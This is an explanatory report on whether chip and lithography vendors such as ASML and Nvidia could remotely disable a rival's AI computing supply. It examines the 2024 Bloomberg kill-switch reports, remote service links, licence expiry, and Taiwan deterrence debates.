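# Can chip and lithography vendors remotely shut down a rival's AI computing supply?

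## What is a vendor-held switch, and which parts of AI computing could have one?

A vendor-held switch is any way for a product's maker to stop it working, or make it work worse, after a customer has bought and installed it. Many everyday products have one. A mobile operator can lock a handset when the buyer misses instalments, and a software company can make an office program read-only when the subscription runs out. Makers of AI computing equipment also have switches like these, on much larger and more expensive products.

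Companies train and run AI models on AI chips, processors built for that work, such as the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) of the American firm Nvidia or the Ascend chips of the Chinese firm Huawei. Factories known as fabs make the chips on discs of silicon, or wafers, with machines from a handful of suppliers. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced of those machines. The South China Morning Post ran the story as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment if mainland China invades*. Whether a government or company could use such switches to stop a rival's AI development quickly and without physical force depends on who keeps what kind of control over which product.

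### From lithography machine to data centre

Engineers design chips with specialised software. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, names Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as the main suppliers. Chip designers mostly rent these tools for a fixed term, so a supplier can cut off a designer by not renewing. This would affect the designer's next chip, but not chips already in production, which no longer need the tools.

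The finished design goes to a fab, where lithography machines use light to print it on the wafer, layer by layer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV) is the older method, and its best machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses 13.5 nanometres, and can often print in one exposure a pattern that takes a DUV machine several. Chinese fabs make their advanced chips with DUV, but each extra exposure takes machine time and can introduce errors that lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

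Only ASML sells EUV machines, and its control over them is the strongest in the supply chain. Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* that each machine is about the size of a school bus and needs constant maintenance from ASML's engineers. In a document it circulated in Washington in 2026, ASML wrote that 314 machines were in use worldwide, that it could automatically detect any interruption or loss of connectivity across the fleet, and that customers could not move a machine without its help. ASML's engineers also handle the components it ships into customers' fabs, according to *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, an Economist article in The Straits Times.

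ASML says none of its EUV machines is in China. American officials suspect otherwise but have published no proof. The switch that Bloomberg described was for the EUV line, so if ASML is right, it would affect fabs in Taiwan, including any that China had captured, while fabs on the Chinese mainland could carry on with DUV. ASML has some hold over those mainland fabs too. It says on its website that its embedded software "steers and controls" all of its lithography systems, as TNW (2024) noted, and DUV-related exports to China brought in about a third of its revenue in 2025. Software that controls a machine could in principle stop it, but this doesn't show that ASML has built a command to do so or has a way to deliver one.

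Besides lithography machines, a fab needs machines that deposit, etch, clean and inspect. Marciniak lists Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA among the leading suppliers and says their machines are not interchangeable. A production line needs every class of machine, along with service engineers and spare parts for each, so ASML is not the only company whose withdrawal could halt a line.

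TSMC, which runs the fab, sells wafers and finished chips, and nobody has shown that it keeps any technical control over them after they ship. It appears in the 2024 report because it owns the machines and can turn them off itself, which doesn't count as a vendor-held switch.

Memory and packaging come after the fab. Packaging joins processor and memory into one working unit. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step of the chain is and found that TSMC does roughly 90 percent of advanced packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of the high-bandwidth memory. These are among the tightest bottlenecks in AI, but they don't give the companies a vendor-held switch, which has to work on goods already delivered. A stack of memory inside a package has no outside connection of its own and needs no service visits, so SK Hynix can refuse to sell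 more memory but can't disable what it has already sold. Counts of suppliers therefore measure power over future deliveries, which is the power that export controls use.

A vendor again has a hold over the finished AI chip, through software. Firmware is low-level software stored on a device that starts it and controls its hardware. A driver is software on the host computer that lets other programs use the chip. Nvidia, which designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to others, writes both for its GPUs. Vendors commonly sign their firmware, so the device rejects any version without the right cryptographic signature. The owner of such a chip cannot write replacement firmware for it but can usually keep running the version it came with, which matters if the owner and vendor fall out. By Akimitsu's figures, one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, so that firm has most of whatever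 hold exists at this step.

Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, and brands such as Dell and Supermicro, then mount the chips on boards and build them into servers. A server has its own firmware, including firmware for a small controller that lets administrators restart the machine or power it down remotely. The owner normally holds the passwords, but the server maker still writes the firmware updates.

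Nvidia will require some AI-specific data centres outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, according to CBS News (2026) in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This gives Nvidia another kind of hold over the chips, but tracking them does not let it switch them off. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require chipmakers to establish where their processors are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) says this would let the authorities find a diverted chip but would give them no means of turning it off.

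Some Chinese companies rent time on chips in overseas data centres instead of owning the chips. The operator can lock a tenant out in minutes by closing its account. This falls outside the definition of a vendor-held switch because no product has changed hands, but it is probably the easiest cut-off in the chain.

### Three kinds of switch

A remote stop is a command sent over a network that disables a working product. Most people picture this when they read "kill switch", and the 2024 report attributed this capability to ASML.

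Licence expiry means that a product stops working because a permission it needs has run out and the vendor has not renewed it. Intel has used the underlying technique in its On Demand licences, which unlock certain functions of a processor, but a customer who declines to pay loses only those functions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a far stronger version for AI chips, called offline licensing, in which the chip works only while it holds an unused, signed permission for a set amount of computing. Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, wanted rules to keep improperly licensed chips from booting up. Infobae now reports that he is planning a bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

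In a service withdrawal, the maker stops providing repairs, spare parts, software updates and engineers' visits, and the product deteriorates. This requires no hidden command or special design, because complex machines depend on their maker's support. The Match Act, another American bill, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict both the sale and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment in China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Yields in Chinese fabs would degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The article does not say who made this estimate, so it is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

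| Kind of switch | Speed | Reversibility | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote stop | Seconds to minutes after the command arrives | A second command can undo it, unless the first erased software or damaged parts | Cut the connection beforehand, filter network traffic, refuse updates, keep copies of the software |
| Licence expiry | Whenever the current permission runs out: hours, or months, depending on its length | A new licence restores the product in full | Hoard licences, ration the work that remains, tamper with the clock or counter, try to break the signature check |
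| Service withdrawal | Months or longer, and uneven from machine to machine | Engineers can return, but worn parts need replacing and the line needs retuning | Stockpile spare parts, strip some machines to feed others, hire the vendor's former staff, train its own |

The speeds in the table count from the moment the vendor acts, so they exclude the time a government and a company might need to agree that it should.

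### The disconnection test

An owner who fears a switch will first think of unplugging the network cable. The disconnection test is whether the product keeps running after that.

Suppose a streaming company wants to take back a film that a traveller has downloaded to a tablet. If the company sends an order to delete the film, the order won't arrive as long as the tablet stays in aeroplane mode. But such downloads often also have a time limit, say thirty days, after which the app won't play the film until it reconnects to the company's server. Staying in aeroplane mode therefore guarantees that the film stops playing on day thirty. The tablet's battery wears out at the same rate whether the tablet is online or offline.

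For a lithography machine or a chip, a remote stop likewise needs a live connection, so it fails once the owner has taken the equipment offline. A licence that needs regular renewal expires if the equipment stays offline. Withdrawing service works whether or not the equipment is online, at least where engineers and parts come to the site. The word "remote" in news reports therefore means less than it seems to, because a switch that depends on the owner staying online is the weakest of the three against an owner who expects trouble.

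A machine that halts after a day without contact with its maker's server looks like a connected product with a remote control, but in these terms it has a licence with a one-day term. A shorter term makes the switch faster, but it also means that an ordinary network failure or a fault at the vendor could stop every honest customer's equipment. O'Gara and colleagues also note that smaller allowances require owners to renew more often. A buyer who understood the arrangement might well refuse it.

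The test assumes that the owner unplugs before the command arrives, but a vendor that gives no warning may send it first. This would probably work only once, because every other customer with reason to worry would disconnect soon afterward. An owner that unplugs early loses whatever remote diagnosis the vendor provides, and ASML says it would notice at once if it lost contact with an EUV machine.

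### Installed stock and new supply

A switch that works technically may still not affect the computing it is meant to stop. Disabling a fab's machines reduces a country's new supply, the chips it makes or buys each month, but doesn't affect its installed stock, the chips it already runs.

Shutting down a country's AI chips would reduce its computing supply much sooner than shutting down its lithography machines. Suppose a country runs one million AI chips and adds 50,000 a month, ignoring chips that wear out. If every lithography machine in its fabs stopped tonight, it would still have a million chips tomorrow and could keep training models. The stock would even grow for a while, because wafers past their last exposure could still be finished and packaged. After a year without new chips, the country would have 1 million rather than 1.6 million, a shortfall of 37.5 percent. If the chips stopped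 instead and the fabs kept running, the country would lose all one million overnight and need twenty months to replace them.

So a switch on machines takes effect slowly, but its effect grows for as long as the machines stay down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty with commentary, proposes stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips for the same reason, because the equipment can produce chips for many years. Machines are also easier to reach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that fewer than twenty fabs are necessary for AI chip production. By contrast, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence alone already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and a switch on chips would have to work on nearly all of a rival's stock to stop its training.

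A switch designed into future chips would not affect chips already sold. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are making growing numbers of chips without such mechanisms and that hardware changes could take several years to reach production, so they particularly value methods that could work on existing chips. The limitation is greater for China. Nvidia's revenue from sales to Chinese data centres is near zero, according to an August 2026 company statement cited by The Standard, so few of its future chips would reach China except through smuggling. China's own new supply comes from fabs that print chips with DUV machines that are already installed.

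## What did the 2024 reports say about ASML and TSMC, and what has been confirmed?

Most of what the public has heard about remote shut-offs for lithography machines comes from one Bloomberg story, published on 21 May 2024, the day after Taiwan inaugurated Lai Ching-te as president. Bloomberg Law carried it as *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan*, and the South African site TechCentral reprinted the full text. Seven journalists worked on the story, and all their sources on the shut-off were anonymous.

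### What the sources told Bloomberg

The broadest claim, which also has the vaguest sourcing, is Bloomberg's report that ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the world's most sophisticated chipmaking machines if China invades Taiwan. Bloomberg attributed this to "people familiar with the matter" and did not say how many.

Bloomberg was more precise about the background. Two of its sources said American officials had privately asked their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts what would happen if Chinese aggression escalated into an attack on Taiwan. Two others said that when the Dutch government met with ASML about the threat, the company reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. The same two said the Netherlands had run simulations of a possible invasion to better assess the risks. So at least four people spoke to Bloomberg, but whenever it gave the number of sources for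 a claim, there were two. Readers don't know whether any of the four worked for ASML.

The two sources on the Dutch meeting said ASML had told officials it could switch the machines off. They did not say anyone had seen it do so. ASML had a motive to sound confident. Earlier that year the Dutch government had begun, at American urging, to halt exports of ASML's next-best machines to China, and a company under that pressure gains if officials believe its products in Taiwan are safe from capture. But ASML depends on the same government for its export licences, so misleading it about a war scenario would have been reckless. The assurance is some evidence that ASML could switch the machines off, but a test would be stronger evidence.

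Bloomberg described the mechanism in one sentence, citing people whose number it again did not give. They said that an EUV machine needs regular servicing and updates, and that as part of this ASML can remotely force a shut-off "which would act as a kill switch". This suggests that ASML would use an existing maintenance function rather than a special device built for wartime. Bloomberg specified that the shut-off applies to the EUV line, but did not report whether the stop would be temporary or permanent, how long it would take, or whether the machine would have to be online.

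The sources also said that ASML could stop servicing the machines. EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, so a captured fab would become less useful even if the remote shutdown failed.

Spokespeople for ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the American defence and commerce departments did not reply. TNW followed up a day later and also got no comment from ASML.

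### What Bloomberg attributed to TSMC

Bloomberg named both ASML and TSMC in its headline and first sentence, but nearly all the detail after that concerns ASML. It described no meeting where TSMC made a promise and no method TSMC would use to disable anything. The closest it came was a passage on joint service contracts, under which some customers do part of the routine maintenance themselves. These contracts give companies like TSMC access to their own machines' system, which would presumably let TSMC shut its machines down.

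The story closed with a remark by Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, which Bloomberg took as a hint that an invader would find the machines out of order. CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022) aired the interview on 31 July 2022, almost two years before the story, not in September as Bloomberg reported. Zakaria asked whether Beijing might decide it needed total control of such a valuable company. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," Liu answered, because an invasion would leave the factory "non-operable".

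Liu said that the factory depends on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software diagnosis. CNN's rush transcript quotes him as describing a "real time correction" with the outside world. Van Gerven's *TSMC chairman* quotes the phrase as "real-time connection", which makes more sense.

Nearly everything on Liu's list is a physical good that foreign suppliers would stop sending. Only the software diagnosis would run over a network, and he did not mention a switch. His remark therefore supports the view that a captured fab would fail, but it doesn't corroborate the claim that one could be shut down remotely. He also said China would be hurt, because Chinese companies made up about 10 percent of TSMC's business and would suddenly lose their most advanced components. He expected this to make people "think twice".

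### How retellings changed the story

Other outlets repeated the story within days, and several altered it. NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024) added that TSMC "gave the same assurances" as ASML, which Bloomberg had not reported. Heise online's *In case China invades Taiwan* reported that ASML gave its assurance to the American government instead of the Dutch one.

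Some coverage also overstated the switch itself. Data Center Dynamics wrote that ASML had reportedly "installed" a kill switch, probably during servicing, and attributed the invasion simulations to ASML. The Tom's Hardware headline *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* implied that the machines could be destroyed remotely, when the reported feature was a shut-off. TNW noted that ASML's lithography software has millions of lines of code and guessed that it was "not unlikely" that one of them held a kill switch.

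These differences matter because a vendor can reverse a shut-off after a false alarm, whereas a self-destruct would wreck machines that sell for more than €200 million each. None of these outlets cited its own source for the changes.

### A switch for captured machines

Bloomberg's sources were discussing one scenario, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The island makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and TSMC has bought more EUV machines than any other chipmaker. China cannot buy them, so American officials worried that it might seize TSMC's.

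A shut-off in this setting would keep an invader from using machines it did not have before, but it would not affect the chips and DUV machines that China already has. It would also stop the machines that print processors for Nvidia and Apple, so American companies would be the first to lose supply. They would probably lose it anyway if China captured the fabs, but not if the invasion failed.

ASML would also have trouble deciding when to shut the machines down. If it waited until Chinese troops held the fab, the occupiers might already have unplugged the machines, or the fighting might have cut Taiwan's links to the Netherlands. If it acted earlier, it would be shutting down a customer's working factory based on a forecast that the fab would be captured.

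### The Broken Nest argument

The idea of making Taiwan's fabs useless to an invader is older than the Bloomberg story. Its best-known version is *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal. The article uses deterrence theory's distinction between denial, which means convincing an enemy that its attack will fail, and punishment, which means convincing it that the attack may succeed but will bring losses that outweigh the gains. A shut-off would "deny" China the fabs in the everyday sense, but it counts as punishment because it would do nothing to stop an invading force from landing.

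McKinney and Harris think deterrence by denial is losing its force and that China could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China's military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. Threatening a great-power war instead is dangerous, and Beijing may not believe the threat. Following the proverb in their title, that no egg stays whole under a broken nest, McKinney and Harris would rather make Taiwan not worth having.

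The central proposal is a "targeted scorched-earth strategy", in which Taiwan and the United States would threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities. Chinese factories made only 6 percent of the chips China used in 2020, so losing TSMC would paralyse the country's high-tech industries during a war. The economic damage would last for years, which McKinney and Harris expect to worry the Communist Party because its legitimacy rests partly on growth.

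The plan depends on Beijing believing that Taiwan would wreck its most important company. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that an invasion would trigger, public commitments by Taiwan's leaders, and plans to evacuate the engineers who run the fabs. As a precedent, they cite Sweden's threat during the Second World War to destroy its iron ore mines if Germany attacked. They concede that the Taiwanese would have "grave concerns" and that no single punishment on their list, which includes sanctions and guerrilla warfare, would deter China by itself.

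A vendor-held switch, which they did not propose, might make the threat easier for Beijing to believe, because ASML and the Dutch government would not be destroying their own country's leading industry. It would also be a milder threat than destruction, since a conqueror could hope to negotiate the machines back into service. Either threat can deter Beijing only if Beijing knows about it beforehand. heise online interpreted the 2024 disclosures as a warning to China. If that was their purpose, the sources had a reason to make the capability sound dependable.

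### Objections from Taiwan and from deterrence analysts

Taiwan's government rejected the idea of destroying the fabs. In October 2022 Bloomberg reported, citing an unnamed American official, that the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants in the worst case. Taiwan News reported that Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, denied that any such plan was in the works. The defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the military's war games had not included evacuating TSMC staff.

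The subject came up again in 2023, when the American congressman Seth Moulton suggested warning China that the United States would blow up TSMC if China attacked Taiwan. Michèle Flournoy, an American defence policy adviser, argued against him at the same conference. Chiu replied that Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, according to Digital Watch's *Taiwan’s Defense Minister pledges to provide defence to TSMC from US threats*.

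Chen also thought demolition was pointless. In remarks that Tom's Hardware reported, he said TSMC "needs to integrate global elements" before it can make high-end chips, so whoever seized the fabs could not keep them running without foreign equipment and materials. Liu had made the same argument, but Chen was a security official. The argument weakens the case for a remote switch as well as for explosives, because a captured fab would stop anyway once its supplies ran out. A switch could stop it sooner, and how much that matters depends on how long the fab could run on the parts and chemicals it had in stock.

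Analysts have doubted that the threat would deter China. The Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC*, a reply to McKinney and Harris, argues that Xi Jinping would weigh the loss of chips alongside far greater losses. The Party wants a thriving technology sector but does not need one to survive, and Xi has accepted large economic losses before to tighten the Party's control. The reply recommends using TSMC's investments and exports against lesser Chinese pressure, such as incursions by fishing fleets and aircraft, because a threat to withhold chips would be a proportionate response.

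*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, in The National Interest, makes a more practical objection that Taiwan's military needs advanced chips for its missiles, so destroying TSMC during a war would weaken the island's defence. It argues that a chip embargo would threaten China with the same loss and leave the factories standing. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations also calls threats to destroy TSMC unnecessary and counterproductive.

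Only some of this applies to a remote shut-off. Taiwan's need for missile chips is a reason not to act too soon, but ASML could in theory wait until China had captured the fabs. The point about Xi applies in full, because if he would accept losing TSMC's factories, he would also accept capturing them disabled. The shut-off would then limit what China gained from the war but not prevent it.

### The 2026 dispute over a machine in China

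At a meeting in April 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick raised the concern that an EUV machine might have reached China, and ASML had to show that it knew where its machines were. Bloomberg first reported this in June, in a story that Hindustan Times also ran as *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it's concerned China may have top chip*. By then, ASML was circulating a response in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China".

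The document counted 314 machines in operation and 26 that had been taken out of service, which together make up the 340 that ASML says it has ever produced. ASML told American officials that it knew the exact location of every one, the Economist reported in The Straits Times.

Senior American officials, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, and other components that could be used in them. They would not show the evidence, which they called too sensitive, or say whether they had seen signs of a complete machine. ASML replied on the record that it had never shipped China an EUV machine, nor any part or equipment "specially designed" for one. The two statements about components could both be true, because a part that fits both DUV and EUV machines could be used in an EUV machine without having been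 specially designed for it.

Public evidence favours ASML's denial that one of its advanced machines reached China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) says a machine weighs about 180 tonnes and notes that the United States had aired similar suspicions before without producing proof. Many industry experts told the Economist that the shipment of an entire machine was highly unlikely, though some thought components might have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. People briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said on 2 July that his government was not investigating. China's prototype EUV machine is a separate matter because ASML did not build it.

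If a machine were running in China without ASML's knowledge, as suspected, the company's reputation would suffer. It would also mean that ASML's monitoring had failed and that somebody had learned to keep the machine running without ASML's engineers.

### Monitoring is not a remote stop

ASML says in the same document that it automatically detects any "loss of connectivity". This is the firmest public statement about its link to its EUV machines, and it supports the 2024 story only in part. A remote stop needs a connection, and ASML can only detect the loss of a connection if there normally is one.

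A connection that sends reports out of a fab doesn't necessarily let commands in. For ASML to stop a machine from the Netherlands, the machine would have to accept remote commands from ASML, its software would have to obey an order to shut down, and the customer would have to be unable to block or reverse that order. The passages that Bloomberg quoted don't cover any of these requirements.

The detection ASML describes is most useful when a remote stop would not work. If a thief unplugged an EUV machine to move it, ASML would see the connection drop and could alert the authorities, but it could no longer send the machine a command.

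ASML did not mention a shut-off in the quoted passages, but this is only weak evidence that it lacks one, even though the power to disable a stray machine would have reassured Washington. A command would not help against a machine that had gone offline, and chipmakers who pay more than €200 million for a machine may not like hearing that the seller can turn it off. ASML's refusal to comment in 2024 is just as hard to interpret. The company flatly denied the 2026 allegation, so it is willing to contradict some stories, but a denial in 2024 would have undercut what it had reportedly told its own government.

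ASML made the monitoring claim in its own defense, and Bloomberg, which reviewed the document, did not report any outside check of the system. The 26 retired machines are presumably offline, so ASML must be relying on its records for those. The subtitle of Jacobs's article says that ASML can track every EUV system "in real time", but detecting that a machine has stopped sending data is different from tracking its location.

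### Which claims are confirmed

In the table, "confirmed" means that a named person, a company or a government has stated it on the record. The last column shows where the only confirmation is a company's own statement.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American officials raised the danger of an invasion with Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts | Anonymous sources | Two people, to Bloomberg |
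| ASML told the Dutch government it could disable EUV machines remotely | Anonymous sources | Two other people; ASML and the trade ministry declined to comment |
| The Netherlands ran simulations of an invasion | Anonymous sources | The same two people |
| ASML can force a shut-off as part of servicing and updates | Anonymous sources | Number not given; no public demonstration |
| TSMC has its own way to disable the machines | Anonymous sources | Number and method not given; TSMC declined to comment |
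| TSMC's chairman said that a seized fab could not operate | Confirmed | CNN interview, 2022; his reason was dependence on foreign supplies |
| ASML detects when an EUV machine loses its connection | Confirmed as ASML's own claim | Company document that Bloomberg reviewed; no outside check reported |
| An EUV machine has reached China | Anonymous sources, as a suspicion | No evidence made public; ASML denies shipping one |
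| ASML installed a dedicated kill switch | Inferred by commentators | Data Center Dynamics, TNW |
| The switch would destroy the machine | Inferred by commentators | Tom's Hardware headline |
| TSMC gave the same assurances as ASML | Inferred by commentators | NL Times |
| ASML tracks every EUV machine in real time | Inferred by commentators | Subtitle of Jacobs's article |

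## How does ASML reach a machine in a customer's fab, and what could it switch off?

ASML connects to its machines through a commercial service called secureWISE. The most direct public account of this link is *Secure, Remote Equipment Connectivity and Control* (Reback and Gerhardt, 2025), presented at a customer conference in December 2025. Eduard Gerhardt, a systems engineer at ASML, said that the company has used secureWISE since 2005 and that the service supports all of its machines, presumably both DUV and EUV.

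ASML uses the link largely to collect data. It downloads files from the machines, partly on a schedule, and monitors their performance around the clock. An ASML engineer can also view a machine's screen remotely and, "upon operator approval", take control of it. According to Gerhardt, ASML can also "send authorized commands to equipment".

Those authorised commands are the closest match in ASML's own material to the shut-off that Bloomberg's sources described in 2024. But Gerhardt didn't list the commands, and he mentioned operator approval only for screen control. It is therefore unclear who authorises the commands and whether any of them can stop a machine.

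He also listed software patches, but as something that machine data helps with, so this doesn't prove that ASML sends them over the link. The service can certainly carry them. In *secureWISE balancing security and access in semiconductor manufacturing*, PDF Solutions says its server scans files, including software updates, for viruses on their way to a machine. PDF Solutions, an American company, bought secureWISE in 2025 for $130 million, according to Houlihan Lokey, the investment bank that advised the seller.

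### A support session from ASML's office to the machine

The basic design of secureWISE is public because its developers patented it. *Data sharing and networking system for integrated remote tool access* (Perry, 2008) describes a program called eCentre and a network called ServiceNet. Design World's *Manage fab equipment remotely* lists both as components of secureWISE. The product has probably changed since then, but PDF Solutions still describes the same basic design.

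Suppose an EUV machine in Taiwan develops a fault, and an engineer in the Netherlands wants to look at it.

1. The engineer logs in and picks the fab from a list of customers. The request goes through an encrypted tunnel to a ServiceNet hub, which checks whether ASML may connect to that fab. The fab has a single connection to the hub for all the suppliers that use it. It can cut this connection, but it then loses remote help from the other suppliers too. Whoever runs the hub could also refuse to connect the two sides, and that is now an American company.
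2. The request reaches the fab's firewall. The fab writes the firewall's rules and can block ASML here.
3. A secureWISE server inside the fab checks who the engineer is and what he or she may do, and keeps a log. An administrator employed by the fab decides which outsiders can join a session, which machines they can reach and which data they see. The administrator can make the session view-only or end it. According to *ILS Technology updates secureWISE*, fabs can delegate this job to section heads or to the person responsible for a single machine.
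4. If the engineer wants to send a file, it first goes to a staging area, a secure server in the fab. The administrator controls what types of file can continue to the machine, and when.
5. If the engineer wants to operate the machine, an operator, who is typically standing next to it, gives or refuses the final approval. The engineer can then work as if physically present, though only one person can have control at a time.

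A fab that doesn't trust ASML can therefore refuse at every stage, so it is hard to see how ASML could "force" a shut-off, as Bloomberg's sources put it, against the customer's will. ASML could do so if the fab had given standing permission for certain commands. Some traffic already flows without case-by-case approval, since PDF Solutions advertises scheduled, unattended transfers in *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment*.

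The other possibility is that the shut-off is already in the machine's software. A fab can refuse an update but can hardly inspect the millions of lines of code that come with the machine. A virus scanner would probably not flag a shut-off that ASML had written itself.

Chipmakers have been strict about what ASML can see. ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data, according to the Taipei Times (2024) version of Bloomberg's story. When the pandemic stopped ASML's experts from travelling in 2020, the company had to persuade fabs to let engineers on site wear headsets with cameras. *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic* (Wolff Zatezalo, 2020) quotes an ASML manager as saying that a streaming camera in a fab was still "very taboo".

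That episode also showed how much of the work has to be done on site. In *Pandemic accelerates ASML's adoption of AR*, Van Gerven (2020) describes a team that couldn't explain a pressure problem while installing an EUV machine in Taiwan. ASML had used secureWISE for fifteen years by then, but it would still normally have flown in an expert at once. Quarantine would have kept him from starting for at least two weeks.

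### Remote links from other equipment makers

Houlihan Lokey says that more than 100 equipment vendors use secureWISE. PDF Solutions says it reaches over 300 fabs and tens of thousands of machines, in *Addressing semiconductor cybersecurity challenges through industry standards and secure frameworks*. Neither company names the vendors, so it is unclear whether Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron use it or what their links allow them to do.

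Applied Materials has been more open about its remote link. Farah, writing for the company in 2020, said that customers control the link's security, including the passwords, and can decline to have the link. If they do, Applied's engineers come to the fab and connect to the machine there, so its machines evidently don't need a permanent connection to the company.

### What the software does in an EUV machine

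An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of tin many thousands of times a second, turning each droplet into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Mirrors direct the light onto a mask, which carries the chip's pattern, and from there onto the wafer. The mask and the wafer each sit on a stage, a table that moves very fast and has to stop in exactly the right place.

Software coordinates all of this. *Byte-sized engineering* (Lalou, 2024) reports that ASML's engineers described controlling a 100-kilogram piece of metal that accelerates like a Formula 1 car. A typical ASML machine has up to thirty computers communicating with each other, according to Bits&Chips. *Early involvement 2.0* (van Beek and van Hees, 2023) reports that an EUV machine has about 1,500 sensors and produces 4.5 terabytes of data a day. Sending all of that to the Netherlands would require a sustained rate of more than 400 megabits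 a second per machine, so much of the processing presumably happens on site.

The machine needs so many sensors because its parts and the wafer keep changing slightly. The light heats the mirrors, the air pressure varies and no material is perfect. ASML says its metrology software measures the resulting errors, which are smaller than a nanometre, and calculates how the hardware should compensate.

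A silicon wafer 300 millimetres across grows by almost 800 nanometres if it warms by one degree Celsius. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) gives 1.1 nanometres as the specification for how closely patterns from two machines of the same EUV model must line up. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and the wires in one layer have to meet the contacts in the next. A machine that couldn't measure and correct its errors might still fire its laser and move its stages, but the layers would be misaligned and the fab would have to scrap the wafers.

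ASML's machines still need calibration after they leave the factory. Van Wijk and van Heijningen, in *Model-Driven Production Software Development for Calibration at ASML*, say that the machines need many calibrations and that ASML puts dedicated software on them to maintain performance for their whole lifetime. ASML could therefore stop useful production without stopping the machine if it could make that software fail. But cutting the network link wouldn't by itself remove the software, because it runs on the machine.

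### Four things a shut-off could mean

Bloomberg's sources spoke only of a "shut-off". The term could mean at least four things, and the owner's chances of recovery differ greatly between them.

The machine might stop and fail to restart. It is documented that ASML's software controls the machine and that an ASML engineer can operate its screen remotely once the operator agrees. The engineer could then presumably do whatever an operator can, including an ordinary stop, after which the fab's staff could restart and recalibrate the machine. A lock that only ASML can release would be far more serious, but nobody has documented one. To restart a locked machine, the owner would need ASML's help, an older copy of the software without the lock, or a way to break the lock. Writing new software would hardly be feasible. ASML employs more than 4,000 software engineers, by Lalou's count, and designs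 most of its control hardware and software itself, according to Control Design's *Industrial lithography toolmaker taking control to the extreme*.

ASML might also withhold a function that the customer has paid for separately. Maas and colleagues list one such function, an optional alignment feature for one EUV model. If a software licence controls such functions, ASML could let it expire, and the machine would print less accurately or more slowly. This is an inference, since no public source describes an EUV machine with licences that expire. If ASML cooperated, a new licence would restore the function without replacing any parts.

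A faulty update has a better-documented route into the machine. Bloomberg's sources connected the shut-off with servicing and updates, and PDF Solutions confirms that secureWISE can deliver updates. There is no evidence that ASML has prepared an update to disable a machine. Perry's design stores the old version of a file before replacing it, so an administrator can restore it if the new one causes trouble. Perry designed this for honest mistakes, but a maker that wanted the change to last could write software that blocks a return to an earlier version. Restoring thirty computers that depend on each other is also harder than restoring one file, and the fab would have to recalibrate the machine before it could print again.

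Finally, a command might damage parts. The only public basis for this is the overstated Tom's Hardware headline about self-destruction. Software that moves heavy parts at high speed could in principle damage them, but builders of such machines usually add protections that work independently of the main software. Perry mentions a separate safety server that interacts with the machine's hardware. ASML hasn't published how its protections would respond to a harmful command. Physical damage would be the slowest kind of stop to undo, since the owner would need new parts and people who can install and adjust them.

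### Does an EUV machine stop when its owner cuts the link?

No public source answers this. The available evidence suggests that the machine keeps running, at least for a while.

Some evidence suggests that ASML's EUV machines keep running when they lose their connection. In a document it circulated in Washington in 2026, ASML was trying to show that none of these machines could be running unseen in China. An automatic shutdown would have supported that case, but the passages that Jacobs quoted mention only that ASML would notice a lost connection. This is weak evidence, but automatic shutdowns would also be expensive for customers. PDF Solutions gives the availability of the secureWISE server as 99.904 percent, which amounts to more than eight hours of downtime a year. ASML says that a machine that is down can cost the customer thousands of euros a minute. At 2,000 euros a minute, a machine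 that stopped with every outage would cost its owner about a million euros a year, not counting the time needed to get it printing properly again.

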